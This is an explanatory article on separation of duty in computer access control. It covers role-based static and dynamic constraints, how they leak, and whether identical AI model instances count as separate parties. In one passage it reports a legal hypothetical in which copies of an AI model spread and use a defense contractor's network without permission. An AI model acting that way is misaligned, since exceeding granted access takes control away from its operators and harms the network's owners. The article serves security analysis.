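# Separation of duty over sequences of actions, and whether AI agents can count as separate parties

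## Why tasks are divided between people, and the terms used

Separation of duty is the rule that no single party may complete a sensitive task alone. Accountants often call it segregation of duties. An organization follows it by dividing a task into steps and assigning them to different people, so that the employee who orders goods does not also approve the order, and the one who approves a payment does not also write the check. The practice is much older than computers. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have tried to enforce it in software, and they have had to define things that people in a paper-based office could leave to common sense, such as which steps belong to the same task and what counts as two people.

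Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, worked through a small case that is useful for nearly every form of the rule. A company pays its bills by voucher, a form that states how much it owes and which account the money comes from. A clerk prepares the voucher. A supervisor approves it. A clerk then issues the check, which debits the account, and this must be a different clerk from the one who prepared the voucher. Call the clerks Ann and Carol and the supervisor Bob, and give them two vouchers, V1 and V2, to get through in a day:

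| Voucher | Prepares | Approves | Issues the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Ann | Bob | Carol |
| V2 | Carol | Bob | Ann |

Ann and Carol swap tasks between the two vouchers, which Sandhu's rule allows. A clerk may prepare some vouchers and issue checks on others, but Ann may not issue the check on V1 because she prepared V1.

### Fraud and error

Suppose first that Ann could do everything herself. She could make out V1 to a supplier that does not exist, approve it, write the check and keep the money without anyone else handling the form. Once the company divides the steps, she needs Bob's signature and Carol's check. She has to bring at least one of them in on the scheme or get a false voucher past them, and both are dangerous for her. Bob might refuse, report her, or go along with it and confess a year later. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) gives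 this deterrence as the purpose of the rule. Fraud remains possible, but a fraud that takes two people carries a much higher risk of disclosure and capture than a fraud that takes one, so fewer people try it.

Sandhu reckons that a fraud on the voucher would require two clerks and a supervisor to collude. This is true only if all three do their jobs. If Bob signs every voucher he receives and Carol pays whatever Bob has signed, Ann needs no accomplice. Sandhu points out that in a paper office, only employees enforce the rule, by refusing to process improper vouchers, and audits find violations afterwards. Some accomplices are also easier to recruit than others. Botha and Eloff, in *Separation of duties for access control enforcement in workflow environments*, give the example of two brothers, John and Jack, who should not approve each other's orders. Although they are separate people, either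 could propose a fraud to the other with little risk.

Now suppose that Ann is honest but tired, and she types $9,400 for a $4,900 invoice. Deterrence doesn't help here because she isn't trying to cheat. Bob finds the mistake when he compares the voucher with the invoice. Here the purpose of dividing the task is to catch errors, which, unlike deterrence, depends on Bob noticing what Ann missed.

The literature tends to treat preventing fraud and preventing errors as a single purpose. Sandhu writes of preventing "fraud and errors", as do Botha and Eloff. The clearest case is *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001), where the stated motivation is to ensure that neither fraud nor major errors can occur "without deliberate collusion of multiple users". That is roughly right for fraud, except when people sign carelessly, but it is wrong for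 errors, because two people can overlook the same wrong digit without agreeing on anything. Separation stops deterring fraud when people collude and stops catching errors when they share a blind spot, so a safeguard against one of these failures may do nothing about the other. Ferraiolo and colleagues mention that organizations give the separate tasks to people with different skills or divergent interests. They present this as a way to make collusion less likely, but arguably it is divergent interests that discourage collusion, while different skills help the second person catch the first person's mistakes.

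So a second person can serve one purpose and not the other. If Bob is Ann's husband and a meticulous bookkeeper, he will catch her typing errors but do little to deter fraud. If he is a stern stranger who never reads the amounts, Ann may be too afraid to suggest a scheme to him, but the $9,400 will still go through.

### Where the computer rule came from

The usual starting point in computer security is Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which lists eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One of them, "separation of privilege", is that a lock that needs two keys is more robust and more flexible than a lock that needs one. They credited this observation to R. Needham, who made it in 1973. Once the lock is shut, they reasoned, its owner can keep the two keys in different places and make different holders responsible for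 them, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. The principle therefore protects against both error and dishonesty. Their examples were the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two different people both give the correct command.

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the key holders could be "distinct programs, organizations, or individuals", so they allowed a program to be one of the two parties. They did not specify in the passage what would make two programs distinct, which was not a pressing question in 1975.

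The other founding text is David Clark and David Wilson's 1987 comparison of military and commercial security policies. Military policy was mostly about keeping secrets from unauthorized readers. Businesses, they argued, worry more about integrity, which means keeping records correct and safe from improper changes. In Simon and Zurko's summary, Clark and Wilson made separation of duty one of two major mechanisms against fraud and error. The other was the well-formed transaction, which lets users change important data only by running approved programs that take the records from one valid state to another. Such programs can guarantee that the ledger balances, but not that the forty chairs on voucher V1 arrived. Separation of duty is meant to guard against such mismatches between the data and what they describe, and Clark and Wilson implemented it by dividing each process into steps and having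 a different person perform each one. They also suggested picking those people at random to make collusion harder. They applied the same principle to the software, so whoever certifies an approved program may not run it.

Much of this still depended on one careful person, the security administrator, who decided by hand who could run which program on which data and had to keep the duties separate while doing so. Simon and Zurko note that administrators rarely repeated this work because it was so laborious, so permissions stayed fixed. The model also did not record who had certified a program, so the administrator had to remember it.

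### The vocabulary of access control

A computer that takes over from the administrator's memory needs a way to represent people, their jobs and what they have done. Most of the terms come from role-based access control (RBAC), in which people receive permissions only through the jobs they hold. Ferraiolo and colleagues based their proposal on a model from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which says the model became an American national standard in 2004.

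A *user* is a person known to the system. Ferraiolo and colleagues define the user as a human being. They add that the concept could be extended to machines, networks or "intelligent autonomous agents", but they leave these out for simplicity. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, adds the condition that each human being has exactly one user identity. Software can't establish this by itself, so somebody in the organization has to make sure that nobody enrolls twice. Sandhu remarks that real systems often violate this assumption. Separation of duty depends on it, because if Ann can enroll a second time as Anna, she can prepare V1 under one name and issue the check under the other.

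A *principal* is an authenticated identity, typically a login, to which the system grants permissions and under which it records actions. The glossary in Saltzer and Schroeder describes it as the "unit of accountability". One user may have several principals; Ann might have one login for the office and another for working at home. Simon and Zurko therefore want administrators to be able to group all the principals that belong to one user, because duties have to be separate between users and "not just principals". The mismatch can also run the other way, when several people share a login and the system cannot tell which of them acted. (Lawyers use "principal" for the person on whose behalf an agent acts. The access-control term does not carry that meaning.)

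An *object* is whatever the system protects, such as a file, a database record or, in the running example, a voucher. A *permission* is approval to perform some operation on one or more objects: to approve V1, say. A *role* is a named set of permissions that corresponds to a job. The company has two, clerk and supervisor. The clerk role carries the permissions to prepare vouchers and to issue checks, and the supervisor role carries the permission to approve. Ferraiolo and colleagues write the assignment of users to roles as a relation,

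$$UA \subseteq USERS \times ROLES,$$

which is simply a list of pairs such as (Ann, clerk) and (Bob, supervisor). One user may have many roles and one role many users. A second list of the same kind pairs permissions with roles.

A *session* is a period in which a user works with some of their roles switched on. What a user can do in session $s$ is the union of the permissions of the roles active in it:

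$$\bigcup_{r \,\in\, \text{roles}(s)} \text{permissions}(r).$$

Sessions exist because people often hold more authority than they need at the moment. Botha and Eloff describe Tom, a manager who may approve purchase orders but is currently standing in as a buyer and creating one. While he does that, he should not have permission to approve purchase orders.

Roles and sessions describe what people may do, but the voucher example also depends on what they have already done. Ann's clerk role lets her prepare and issue on both V1 and V2, and neither list stops her from issuing the check on her own voucher. To prevent this, the system needs a *history*, the record of which principal performed which action on which object. Simon and Zurko picture it as a three-dimensional table of yes-or-no entries. With three principals, three actions and two vouchers, the table has eighteen cells, and six of them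 hold a yes at the end of the day in the example. One of the six is (Ann, prepare, V1), and the system can work out from it that (Ann, issue, V1) must stay a no.

The entries in a history identify principals, but the rule applies to whoever is acting through them. A *party* is whoever counts as one when a rule requires two. This is easy to apply when everyone in the office is human, because each party is a person. The administrator must then make sure that different logins on a voucher belong to different people.

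### Models, instances and agents

Several things that always go together in a human clerk can be separate in AI software. A language *model* is a program that produces text, and its behavior depends on its *weights*, the numbers set by training. An *instance* is one running copy of a model with its own conversation. A company can start a thousand instances of the same model at once, all with the same weights, though each may have different instructions. Instances have no access to what the others are doing unless somebody connects them.

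An *agent* is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides it into a coordinating wrapper (the agent proper), the language model, and the tools, which are independent software services. The wrapper sends the model a description of the task and of the tools it can use. The model sends back text and instructions for the tools, which the wrapper must approve. An agent in Ann's job would pass the invoice to its model, get back an instruction to fill in a voucher for $4,900, and have the accounting software do it. Microsoft (2025) lists similar parts for business agents and adds short-term and long-term memory. Two agents can therefore run on one model and still differ in their tools, instructions, memory and logins.

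The older vocabulary has a term for such programs. Sandhu's 1993 article calls a running program a "subject", and each subject acts on behalf of a single user. On that view, an agent that Ann starts acts for Ann, so if she starts three agents to handle the three steps of V1, one user has done all three.

The case is less clear when a company replaces all three employees with instances of one model, each with its own login and instructions. One prepares V1, the next approves it, and the last issues the check. The history still has three principals and three steps, so software that compares principals will allow the payment. Current systems make such comparisons. In the governed mode of *ContextNest* (2026), a system for vetting the documents that AI agents rely on, the principal who publishes a version must differ from the one who wrote it. *L3M* (2026), a framework for running agents, goes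 further and splits a job between two agents, one of which builds software that only the other can run.

Sandhu counted differently in 1990, when he considered what should happen if programs took over the decisions on a voucher. He still wanted three programs, and he rejected the view that one program could do all three steps provided that its programmer did not also operate it. He applied the separation to the people who write, maintain and install the programs, so that no one programmer could modify all three. It would be hard to meet that standard with three copies of one model, since their weights all come from the same developer and the same training.

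Lawyers have faced the same difficulty. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) ask whether eighteen copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, are one agent, because they began as identical copies, or eighteen, because each has its own tasks and memory. In their hypothetical example, one copy starts the other seventeen to speed up a home internet connection and ends up, together with other companies' models, using a defense contractor's network without permission.

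If Ann, Bob and Carol are three copies of one model, whether they satisfy the voucher rule may depend on the company's purpose in having it. The rule deters fraud only if Ann takes a risk by proposing one to Bob, and it is not obvious that one copy of a model risks anything by approaching another. If the purpose is to catch errors, Bob has to notice what Ann missed, and a copy of Ann may well miss it too.

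## Static separation: roles one person may never hold together

The simplest way to stop Ann from paying a voucher she prepared is never to give her both jobs. Simon and Zurko call this strong exclusion, and most other authors call it static separation of duty. Two roles are strongly exclusive if no one person may ever perform both. In Simon and Zurko's example, no one who may act as Order Creator may ever act as Order Approver. The software enforces this when an administrator sets up or changes the roles, by comparing their membership lists and refusing any assignment that would put the same person on both. It has nothing further to check once people start work.

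The company keeps the two roles apart so that nobody can complete a payment alone. Kuhn's *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty* (1997) states this aim separately from the rule about roles, as a "safety condition" that no single user may hold every permission a task requires. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, extends the condition to tasks that should take three or more people.

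### At least k people

Take a task that needs $n$ permissions, $p_1$ to $p_n$, and decide that it should take at least $k$ people, where $1 < k \leq n$. Li and colleagues write this policy as

$$\text{ssod}\langle \{p_1, \ldots, p_n\},\, k \rangle.$$

It means that no $k-1$ users may together hold all $n$ permissions. If $\text{perms}(u)$ is the set of permissions that user $u$ has through all of their roles, the system is safe exactly when

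$$\forall u_1, \ldots, u_{k-1} \in USERS: \quad \bigcup_{i=1}^{k-1} \text{perms}(u_i) \not\supseteq \{p_1, \ldots, p_n\}.$$

In other words, if you pick any $k-1$ people and pool their permissions, something must still be missing. Kuhn's condition is the case $k=2$.

A voucher needs three permissions: prepare, approve and issue. With the clerk and supervisor roles as they stand, the policy comes out like this:

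| Policy | People | Pooled permissions | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k=2$ | Ann | prepare, issue | approve |
| $k=2$ | Carol | prepare, issue | approve |
| $k=2$ | Bob | approve | prepare, issue |
| $k=3$ | Ann and Carol | prepare, issue | approve |
| $k=3$ | Ann and Bob | prepare, approve, issue | nothing |
| $k=3$ | Carol and Bob | prepare, approve, issue | nothing |

The company satisfies the policy for $k=2$ but fails it for $k=3$. Sandhu's rule requires three different people to handle each voucher, and $k=2$ does not guarantee this, since Ann could prepare V1, get Bob's approval and then issue the check herself. To reach $k=3$, the company has to split the clerk's job so that, for example, Ann only prepares vouchers and Carol only issues checks. But then Carol can no longer prepare V2 and Ann can no longer issue its check. Sandhu's rule permits both, because it applies to each voucher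 separately, whereas a static policy limits what Ann can do to any voucher.

Some tasks need more than one such policy. Li and colleagues take a purchase with four steps: placing the order, recording the invoice, confirming that the goods arrived, and authorizing payment. They suggest requiring at least three people for the whole purchase and at least two for ordering and paying. Suppose Alice works in both the warehouse and finance, so she can confirm deliveries and authorize payments, while a colleague in accounting and quality control can record invoices and place orders. Neither can both order and pay, but together they can do all four steps, so the company meets the two-person policy but breaks the three-person one. Conversely, if one employee could both order and pay, and two others each held one of the remaining permissions, the company would meet the three-person policy but break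 the two-person one.

### Mutually exclusive roles

Role-based systems usually enforce these policies indirectly, by limiting which roles one user may hold. The general form is the statically mutually exclusive role constraint,

$$\text{smer}\langle \{r_1, \ldots, r_m\},\, t \rangle, \qquad 1 < t \leq m,$$

under which no user may be a member of $t$ or more of the $m$ roles. The commonest version has $t = m = 2$, which is just an exclusive pair.

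For the voucher company and $k=2$, it is enough to make clerk and supervisor an exclusive pair, so that nobody may hold both roles. For $k=3$, no constraint on these two roles can enforce the policy. If Ann holds one role and Bob holds the other, neither can violate any constraint, yet together they can complete a payment, so the company has to redesign the roles. Li and colleagues prove the general result that if some $k-1$ roles together carry all the permissions, and none of those roles inherits from another role, no set of constraints can enforce the policy.

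Suppose each step of a payment has its own role, called preparer, approver and issuer. If nobody may hold two of the three roles, every payment requires three people. If people may hold two roles but not all three, a payment requires at least two people, and one person may be both preparer and issuer. Provided each role has at least one member, both constraints are exact, meaning they forbid nothing the policy would allow.

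Li and colleagues prove that, for a single requirement of this kind on a set of roles, exact constraints exist only at these two extremes, where $k=2$ or $k$ equals the number of roles. Between them, any constraints that enforce the policy also forbid some harmless arrangements. If each of the four purchasing steps has its own role and the policy requires three people, one constraint that works is that nobody may hold two of the warehouse, accounting and finance roles. But this forbids an arrangement in which one employee works in both the warehouse and accounting, a second places orders and a third authorizes payments, even though a purchase would take all three people and so satisfy the policy. The administrator can choose a different three roles to keep apart, but each choice leaves one role unconstrained and forbids some other harmless combination. Wang and Li remark in *Direct Static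 Enforcement of High-Level Security Policies* that constraints generated from a policy are usually stricter than the policy.

### A constraint that looks right and leaks

Constraints can also be too loose, which is harder to notice. Suppose the company starts with clerks and supervisors and makes the two roles exclusive. Later it adds a mailroom role for entering vouchers when the post piles up, and a cashier role for issuing checks when both clerks are out.

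| Role | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Clerk | prepare, issue |
| Supervisor | approve |
| Mailroom | prepare |
| Cashier | issue |

Bob, a supervisor, also takes on the mailroom and cashier roles. He is not a clerk, so the software finds no violation, but he can now prepare, approve and pay a voucher to himself. Kuhn described the general case, in which a user gets all the privileges of an excluded role by holding two other roles.

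A role hierarchy can hide the same problem behind a single assignment. Members of a senior role automatically count as members of the roles below it and receive their permissions. If the company puts a "head of accounts" role above supervisor, mailroom and cashier and gives it to Dana, her record lists one role, but she holds all three permissions. The constraint is still satisfied because she does not inherit the clerk role.

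If the company had placed head of accounts above clerk and supervisor, a check that counts inherited roles would have caught the conflict, but one that looks only at direct assignments would still have missed it. Li and colleagues count inherited roles as memberships, in line with the American standard for role-based access control. Kuhn showed that in his model two exclusive roles cannot share a senior role, which also rules out a "root" role that includes every other role.

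Under Kuhn's remedy, which he calls complete exclusion, a permission that belongs to an exclusive role may not appear in any other role. He proved that this is sufficient for safety if the company splits the task's permissions among exclusive roles and applies the exclusion when it assigns people to them. The voucher company would have to abolish the mailroom and cashier roles or take away their permissions. Li and colleagues' less restrictive method is to list every minimal set of roles that covers the whole task and, for $k=2$, forbid anyone to hold a complete set. The voucher company has two such sets, {clerk, supervisor} and {supervisor, mailroom, cashier}, so one additional constraint stops both Bob and Dana.

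The original constraint never changed, but it stopped being adequate when somebody created new roles. Li and colleagues blame part of the trouble on terminology, because the American standard gives the name "static separation of duty" to the role constraint itself. An administrator who follows that usage may set up exclusive roles without recording which task they protect or how many people it should take, and then has nothing to compare the constraints with when the roles change. This seems right to me as a matter of record-keeping as much as logic, since people leave out the policy even though it takes only one line to write.

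### What a computer can check

An administrator can put three questions to a computer, and Li and colleagues worked out how hard each one is.

| Question | Complexity | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Do the current role assignments satisfy the policy? | coNP-complete | At every new assignment, if the administrator checks the policy directly |
| Do the current role assignments satisfy the role constraints? | Polynomial time | At every new assignment, if the administrator relies on constraints |
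| Do the constraints guarantee the policy, whatever roles people receive later? | coNP-complete, even for exclusive pairs and $k=2$ | When a role's permissions or the hierarchy change |

A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class coNP if short evidence can prove a "no". For the policy, the evidence is a list of $k-1$ people who can together do everything. To prove a "yes", the computer may have to rule out every group of that size. A coNP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, and all known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

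The difficulty of the direct check comes from $k$. Li and colleagues cite a European bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. With $k=2$, a program checks 40,000 people one at a time, which is easy. With $k=3$, a program that tries every group must check about 800 million pairs, and with $k=4$ more than ten trillion groups of three. The label therefore need not worry an administrator who only wants to prevent anyone from acting alone.

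Wang and Li timed a more sophisticated direct check on a 2007 workstation, using a broader kind of policy that can also require particular qualifications. For a task with ten permissions, the check took 1.0 second with ten users, 5.8 seconds with twenty and 97.7 seconds with forty. Checking a different forty-user system, which violated the policy, took only 5.7 seconds, presumably because the program could stop at the first offending group. A modern computer would be faster, but the steep growth in time as users are added is discouraging.

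Checking the role constraints is much easier. The program counts how many of the listed roles each person holds and compares the number with $t$. When Carol gets a new role, the program only has to recount hers.

Verifying that the constraints enforce the policy is hard because they must do so for every role assignment an administrator might make in future. Bob's combination of supervisor, mailroom and cashier was a danger as soon as all three roles existed, even if nobody held them all yet. With twenty roles, one person could hold any of about a million combinations. Li and colleagues found it surprising that the problem is coNP-complete even for exclusive pairs and $k=2$, where checking the policy directly is easy. They wrote that the result "casts doubts on the effectiveness" of an approach that researchers had used for years without questioning it.

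They don't recommend giving it up, however. Verification depends on the roles, which are far fewer than the users, and the administrator needs to repeat it only when the roles change. It also translates into satisfiability, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true, and good solvers exist for that problem. In an earlier version of the paper, Li, Bizri and Tripunitara (2004) say that verification is efficient when a task involves few permissions, as the voucher does. An administrator can also skip verification by generating the constraints from the policy. Still, the direct check seems better for a plain two-person policy, since it takes one pass through the users and cannot fail in the way the clerk–supervisor pair did.

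### Rigid rules and borrowed passwords

All of this assumes that the company can operate with fixed roles. Simon and Zurko call static separation impractical and unrealistic because people often have legitimate reasons to act in two mutually exclusive roles. They take the point from Nash and Poland's 1990 paper *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, which describes a purchasing department where clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorize payment.

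Under static separation, each group would do only its own step. Nash and Poland observed that real departments don't work like this. A purchasing officer with nothing to do enters invoices when there is a backlog, and a supervisor may verify a particularly complex one, but officers never verify invoices they entered themselves. Nash and Poland add that customers would find a supervisor very unhelpful if the supervisor refused to answer an inquiry because company rules prohibited supervisors from doing clerical work.

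If Ann is the voucher company's only preparer and Carol its only issuer, all payments stop when either is out sick. Kuhn acknowledged that some organizations are too small to divide permissions rigidly, and suggested that they could limit which roles a person switches on at the same time and use audits to look for violations afterwards.

Rules that are too strict can also weaken the separation itself. Nash and Poland point out that at lunchtime there may be only one person in the office with the authority for some step. They expect staff to break the rules, for example by "borrowing" passwords, if the rules don't let that person continue. They were discussing a more flexible rule than static separation, so their warning applies even more strongly here. Once Carol lends Ann her password, the history contains two principals for a voucher that only Ann has handled, and the company is worse off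 than if it had openly let Ann do both steps and checked the result.

### The employee who changes jobs

Under Simon and Zurko's definition, no one person may *ever* perform both roles. The usual software checks only that nobody holds both roles now. Li and colleagues show how this weaker check can fail. An employee with permission to order goods places an order. An administrator then revokes that permission and gives him permission to authorize payments instead, and he authorizes the payment for his own order. He never held both permissions at once, so the system counted as safe under the formula before and after the change, even though he completed the task alone.

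This defeats both purposes of the rule. If Bob is dishonest and knows about his transfer, he can place a false order the week before and needs no accomplice. If he ordered the wrong goods by mistake, he is now the person who is supposed to catch the error.

Li and colleagues suggest that, before revoking a permission, the company should clear all unfinished tasks that involve it out of the system, or treat those tasks specially, for instance by keeping a history of them. Their 2004 version instead suggests giving nobody a new permission while they are taking part in an unfinished task. Either remedy would work for orders that the company settles within weeks. Waiting for tasks to finish would be much more awkward in a case from Chadwick, Xu and colleagues, in *Multi-session Separation of Duties (MSoD) for RBAC*, where a bank promotes a cashier to auditor before the annual audit. The new auditor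 could end up examining cash that he handled months earlier, and avoiding this by waiting might delay the promotion for most of a year. Keeping a history is more practical, but a bank that does so is no longer relying on static separation alone.

Chadwick and colleagues raise a further difficulty for organizations that share a system. The static check needs one complete list of who holds which roles. If two organizations assign roles independently, neither can see the other's list, and the same person may get one of two mutually exclusive roles from each.

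### What the static check is good for

If a company has such a list, it can check for violations before anyone handles a voucher. The check needs no record of past actions, so gaps in the logs don't affect it, and an auditor can repeat it from the lists of users, roles and permissions. It also doesn't depend on the software recognizing which actions belong to the same task. If Ann cancels V1 and enters the same false invoice again as V3, a rule that tracks each voucher separately would treat V3 as new, but static separation would still prevent her from approving it.

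Even Nash and Poland's flexible department has one fixed rule, that a data entry clerk may never authorize payments. The voucher company could likewise bar anyone from being both a clerk and a supervisor, with little disruption, since its clerks have no reason to approve anything. A permanent separation would not suit preparing vouchers and issuing checks, because Ann and Carol need to do both, and the danger arises only when one person does both for the same voucher.

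## Dynamic separation: roles one person may not use at the same time

Suppose Bob goes on vacation and the company wants Ann to approve vouchers until he returns. Static separation forbids this, because Ann is a clerk and nobody may be both clerk and supervisor. Under a looser rule in ANSI's draft American standard, *Role Based Access Control* (2003), Ann may hold both roles as long as she never has both active at once. The software applies this rule when Ann starts a session or activates another role.

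The standard's example is an employee who is both a cashier and a cashier supervisor. Supervisors may acknowledge corrections to a cashier's open cash drawer. Before this employee can act as supervisor, she has to drop the cashier role, which forces her to close her drawer. This prevents her from acknowledging corrections to her own open drawer.

### The constraint and its name

The standard writes the rule as a pair $(rs, n)$, where $rs$ is a set of roles and $n$ is a number from 2 up to the size of the set. No session may have $n$ or more of those roles active. Li, Byun and Bertino, in *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role Based Access Control*, give a compact version of the formula:

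$$\forall (rs, n) \in DSD,\ \forall s \in SESSIONS: \quad |\,\text{roles}(s) \cap rs\,| < n.$$

$DSD$ is the list of such pairs, and $\text{roles}(s)$ is the set of roles active in session $s$. The voucher company needs one pair, $(\{\text{clerk}, \text{supervisor}\}, 2)$. Once Ann holds both roles, the software handles her requests like this:

| Ann's request | Roles that would be active | Count | Does the system allow it? |
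|---|---|---|---|
| Start a session as clerk | clerk | 1 | Yes |
| Add supervisor | clerk, supervisor | 2 | No |
| Drop clerk, then add supervisor | supervisor | 1 | Yes |

With a larger set, $n$ can be more than 2. If each step of a payment had its own role and $n$ were 3, Ann could have any two of the roles active at once, but not three.

The standard calls this rule "dynamic separation of duty", but many authors use the term more broadly. Simon and Zurko apply it to every limit on how people activate and use their roles, including limits based on what a person has already done to a particular object, and they call the standard's rule the "simple" variety. Chadwick and colleagues use both meanings when they describe a tax-refund procedure as an example of dynamic separation that the conventional dynamic rule cannot express. Because the term is ambiguous, a company that wants to stop Ann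 from approving her own vouchers might buy a product that advertises dynamic separation but enforces only the rule about active roles. From here on, "dynamic separation" means any limit that a system applies while it runs, and "simple dynamic separation" means the standard's rule.

### Two windows and a senior role

Ann may have two windows open, each with its own session. The formula applies to each session separately, so she could be a clerk in one window and a supervisor in the other. The standard's prose is less definite. It describes limits on the roles a user can activate "within or across a user's sessions", but then defines the rule for a single session.

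An earlier NIST report had closed this gap. Jansen (1998), in *A Revised Model for Role-Based Access Control*, compares the roles of all the programs running on one user's behalf, so Ann's second window would not help her. Ahn and Sandhu, in *The RSL99 Language for Role-Based Separation of Duty Constraints*, distinguish the two versions as session-based and user-based. In the user-based version, the software pools the active roles from all the sessions that user $u$ has open and then counts:

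$$\left|\; rs \cap \bigcup_{s \,\in\, \text{sessions}(u)} \text{roles}(s) \;\right| < n.$$

For a payment system this is clearly the better choice, since opening a second window takes no effort.

Role hierarchies create another gap, as they can for static separation. If Dana's head of accounts role sits above clerk and supervisor, activating it gives her the permissions of both, but the standard's function for activating a role records only the role she named. Neither clerk nor supervisor appears in her session, so the count is zero. Li, Byun and Bertino identified this weakness and suggest that activating a senior role should also activate the roles below it. Dana's count would then be two, and the software would refuse the request.

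### When exclusion applies, and to which permissions

Kuhn classified exclusive roles along two dimensions, one of which is when the exclusion applies. He called static separation authorization-time exclusion and simple dynamic separation run-time exclusion. Authorization-time exclusion implies run-time exclusion, because a person can't activate a role she doesn't hold.

The other dimension is how far the roles' permissions may overlap. Complete exclusion, the remedy for Bob's mailroom and cashier roles, means that no other role may have any of an exclusive role's permissions. Partial exclusion requires only that each of the two exclusive roles have at least one permission that the other lacks. Suppose the company lets supervisors prepare vouchers when there is a backlog. Clerks and supervisors can then both prepare vouchers, but partial exclusion still holds because only clerks can issue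 and only supervisors can approve.

If the exclusive roles together cover the whole task, the combinations have these effects:

| | Complete exclusion | Partial exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization time | No user holds every permission for the task | Other roles may supply the missing permissions |
| Run time | No user has every permission in a single session | Other roles may supply the missing permissions, even in a single session |

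Kuhn proved that partial exclusion is necessary for safety, but it is not sufficient. At run time, Bob can still avoid the clerk role by activating supervisor and cashier together and completing a payment in one session. Complete exclusion prevents this, but at run time it does so only within a single session.

### Logging out and coming back

Give the company the strongest version of the rule, with complete exclusion and a count that covers all of a user's open sessions. Ann, who is standing in for Bob, can still do this:

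| Session | Active role | What Ann does | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | clerk | Prepares V1 | 1 |
| Second | supervisor | Approves V1 | 1 |
| Third | clerk | Issues the check on V1 | 1 |

Ann ends each session before starting the next, so the count never reaches two, and she completes the payment alone without breaking the constraint. The company's history may well show her name on all three steps, but the check uses only the currently active roles.

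Li and colleagues, in their work on mutually exclusive roles, explain why the problem is general. Each session belongs to one user, so a task that requires two people always takes at least two sessions. A limit on what one person can do in a single session therefore can't ensure that a second person takes part. Counting the roles in all of Ann's open sessions together doesn't help either, because her sessions never overlap. Jansen had already called the rule "memoryless" and noted that users can get around it by dropping one role and assuming the other.

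The rule works better for the cash drawer because dropping the cashier role also closes the drawer, which leaves no open drawer for the supervisor to correct. Ending Ann's session doesn't affect V1, which still waits for approval. Simple dynamic separation probably works as a separation of duty only where giving up the first role also finishes the work done in it.

OASIS's *XACML v3.0 Separation of Duties Version 1.0* (2024), a specification for a language in which organizations write access rules, considers making a session last as long as the task, but points out that the steps may take days or weeks. If the company did this for vouchers, Ann would have to remain a clerk until somebody paid V1. She couldn't approve Carol's vouchers in the meantime, even though the company made her a supervisor to do that. The specification calls conflicting roles "only a proxy for conflicting actions".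 This seems right for vouchers, since the company doesn't mind Ann being a supervisor after lunch, as long as she doesn't approve a voucher she prepared that morning.

The rule does ensure that Ann has less authority at any one moment than the company has given her in total. While she works as a clerk, she can't approve a voucher by clicking the wrong button, and a malicious program running in her session can't approve one either. Ferraiolo and colleagues say that limiting a user's active roles can contain the damage from inadvertent errors. Under the general principle of least privilege, people and programs should work with only the permissions they need for the job at hand. Li and colleagues conclude that the rule serves this principle and does not enforce separation of duty at all.

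Dynamic separation does little, however, to prevent fraud or error on the voucher. Ann can steal without an accomplice by logging out and back in with the other role, and she still checks her own typing. The database product Sybase offers both kinds of exclusion. Its manual aptly illustrates the static kind with the roles of payment requestor and payment approver, and the run-time kind with senior auditor and equipment buyer.

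### A record that outlasts the session

Chadwick and colleagues trace the failure to two assumptions in the standard. The first is that a complete list of role assignments is available, which the static rule requires but organizations that share a system may lack. The second, which underlies simple dynamic separation, is that conflicts of interest arise only when a user's conflicting roles are active at the same time. This is false whenever a task runs over several sessions. They therefore check each request for conflicts by comparing it with a record of what the same user did in earlier sessions.

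A rule in their scheme, which they call multi-session separation of duties, has three parts: a set of roles, a number, and a *business context*, which is the stretch of work over which the rule applies. In the case of the bank cashier who becomes an auditor, the rule is

$$\text{MMER}(\{\text{Teller}, \text{Auditor}\},\ 2,\ \text{“Branch=*, Period=!”}).$$

MMER stands for multi-session mutually exclusive roles. The asterisk makes the rule apply across all branches, and the exclamation mark makes it apply to each audit period separately. Anyone who has worked as a teller in any branch during an audit period therefore may not act as an auditor in any branch until the next period. If the bank wrote "Branch=!" instead, a teller in one branch could audit another.

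The system records each request it grants under such a rule, along with the user's identity, the active roles, the operation, the object, the business context and the time. It doesn't record refused requests, because they don't affect later decisions.

Suppose the voucher company adopts the rule $\text{MMER}(\{\text{clerk}, \text{supervisor}\}, 2, \text{“Voucher=!”})$, which treats each voucher as its own context. Ann prepares V1 as a clerk, logs out, returns as a supervisor and tries to approve it:

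1. The software first makes the ordinary check that a supervisor may approve vouchers, which succeeds.
2. It finds that the rule covers V1 and that Ann's current role, supervisor, is one of the two in the rule.
3. It looks for the other role in the record and finds that Ann acted on V1 as a clerk.
4. The total is two, which is the forbidden number, so it refuses the request.

She may still approve V2, provided that she has not acted on it as a clerk. But the rule doesn't stop her from issuing the check on V1 after someone else approves it, because preparing and issuing both belong to the clerk role. For such cases, Chadwick and colleagues have a second kind of rule that lists permissions instead of roles. A rule that allows each person only one of prepare, approve and issue on any voucher would enforce everything Sandhu asked for. (Rules that look at the object a person acts on also exist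 without this machinery.)

The record can't grow forever, so entries have to be deleted once their context ends. A rule may name the last step of its context. In the bank's case this is the step that commits the audit, and once an auditor performs it, the system deletes the entries for that period. If a rule names no last step, the system can sometimes infer that a context has ended because a larger one containing it has ended. Otherwise an administrator has to delete the entries.

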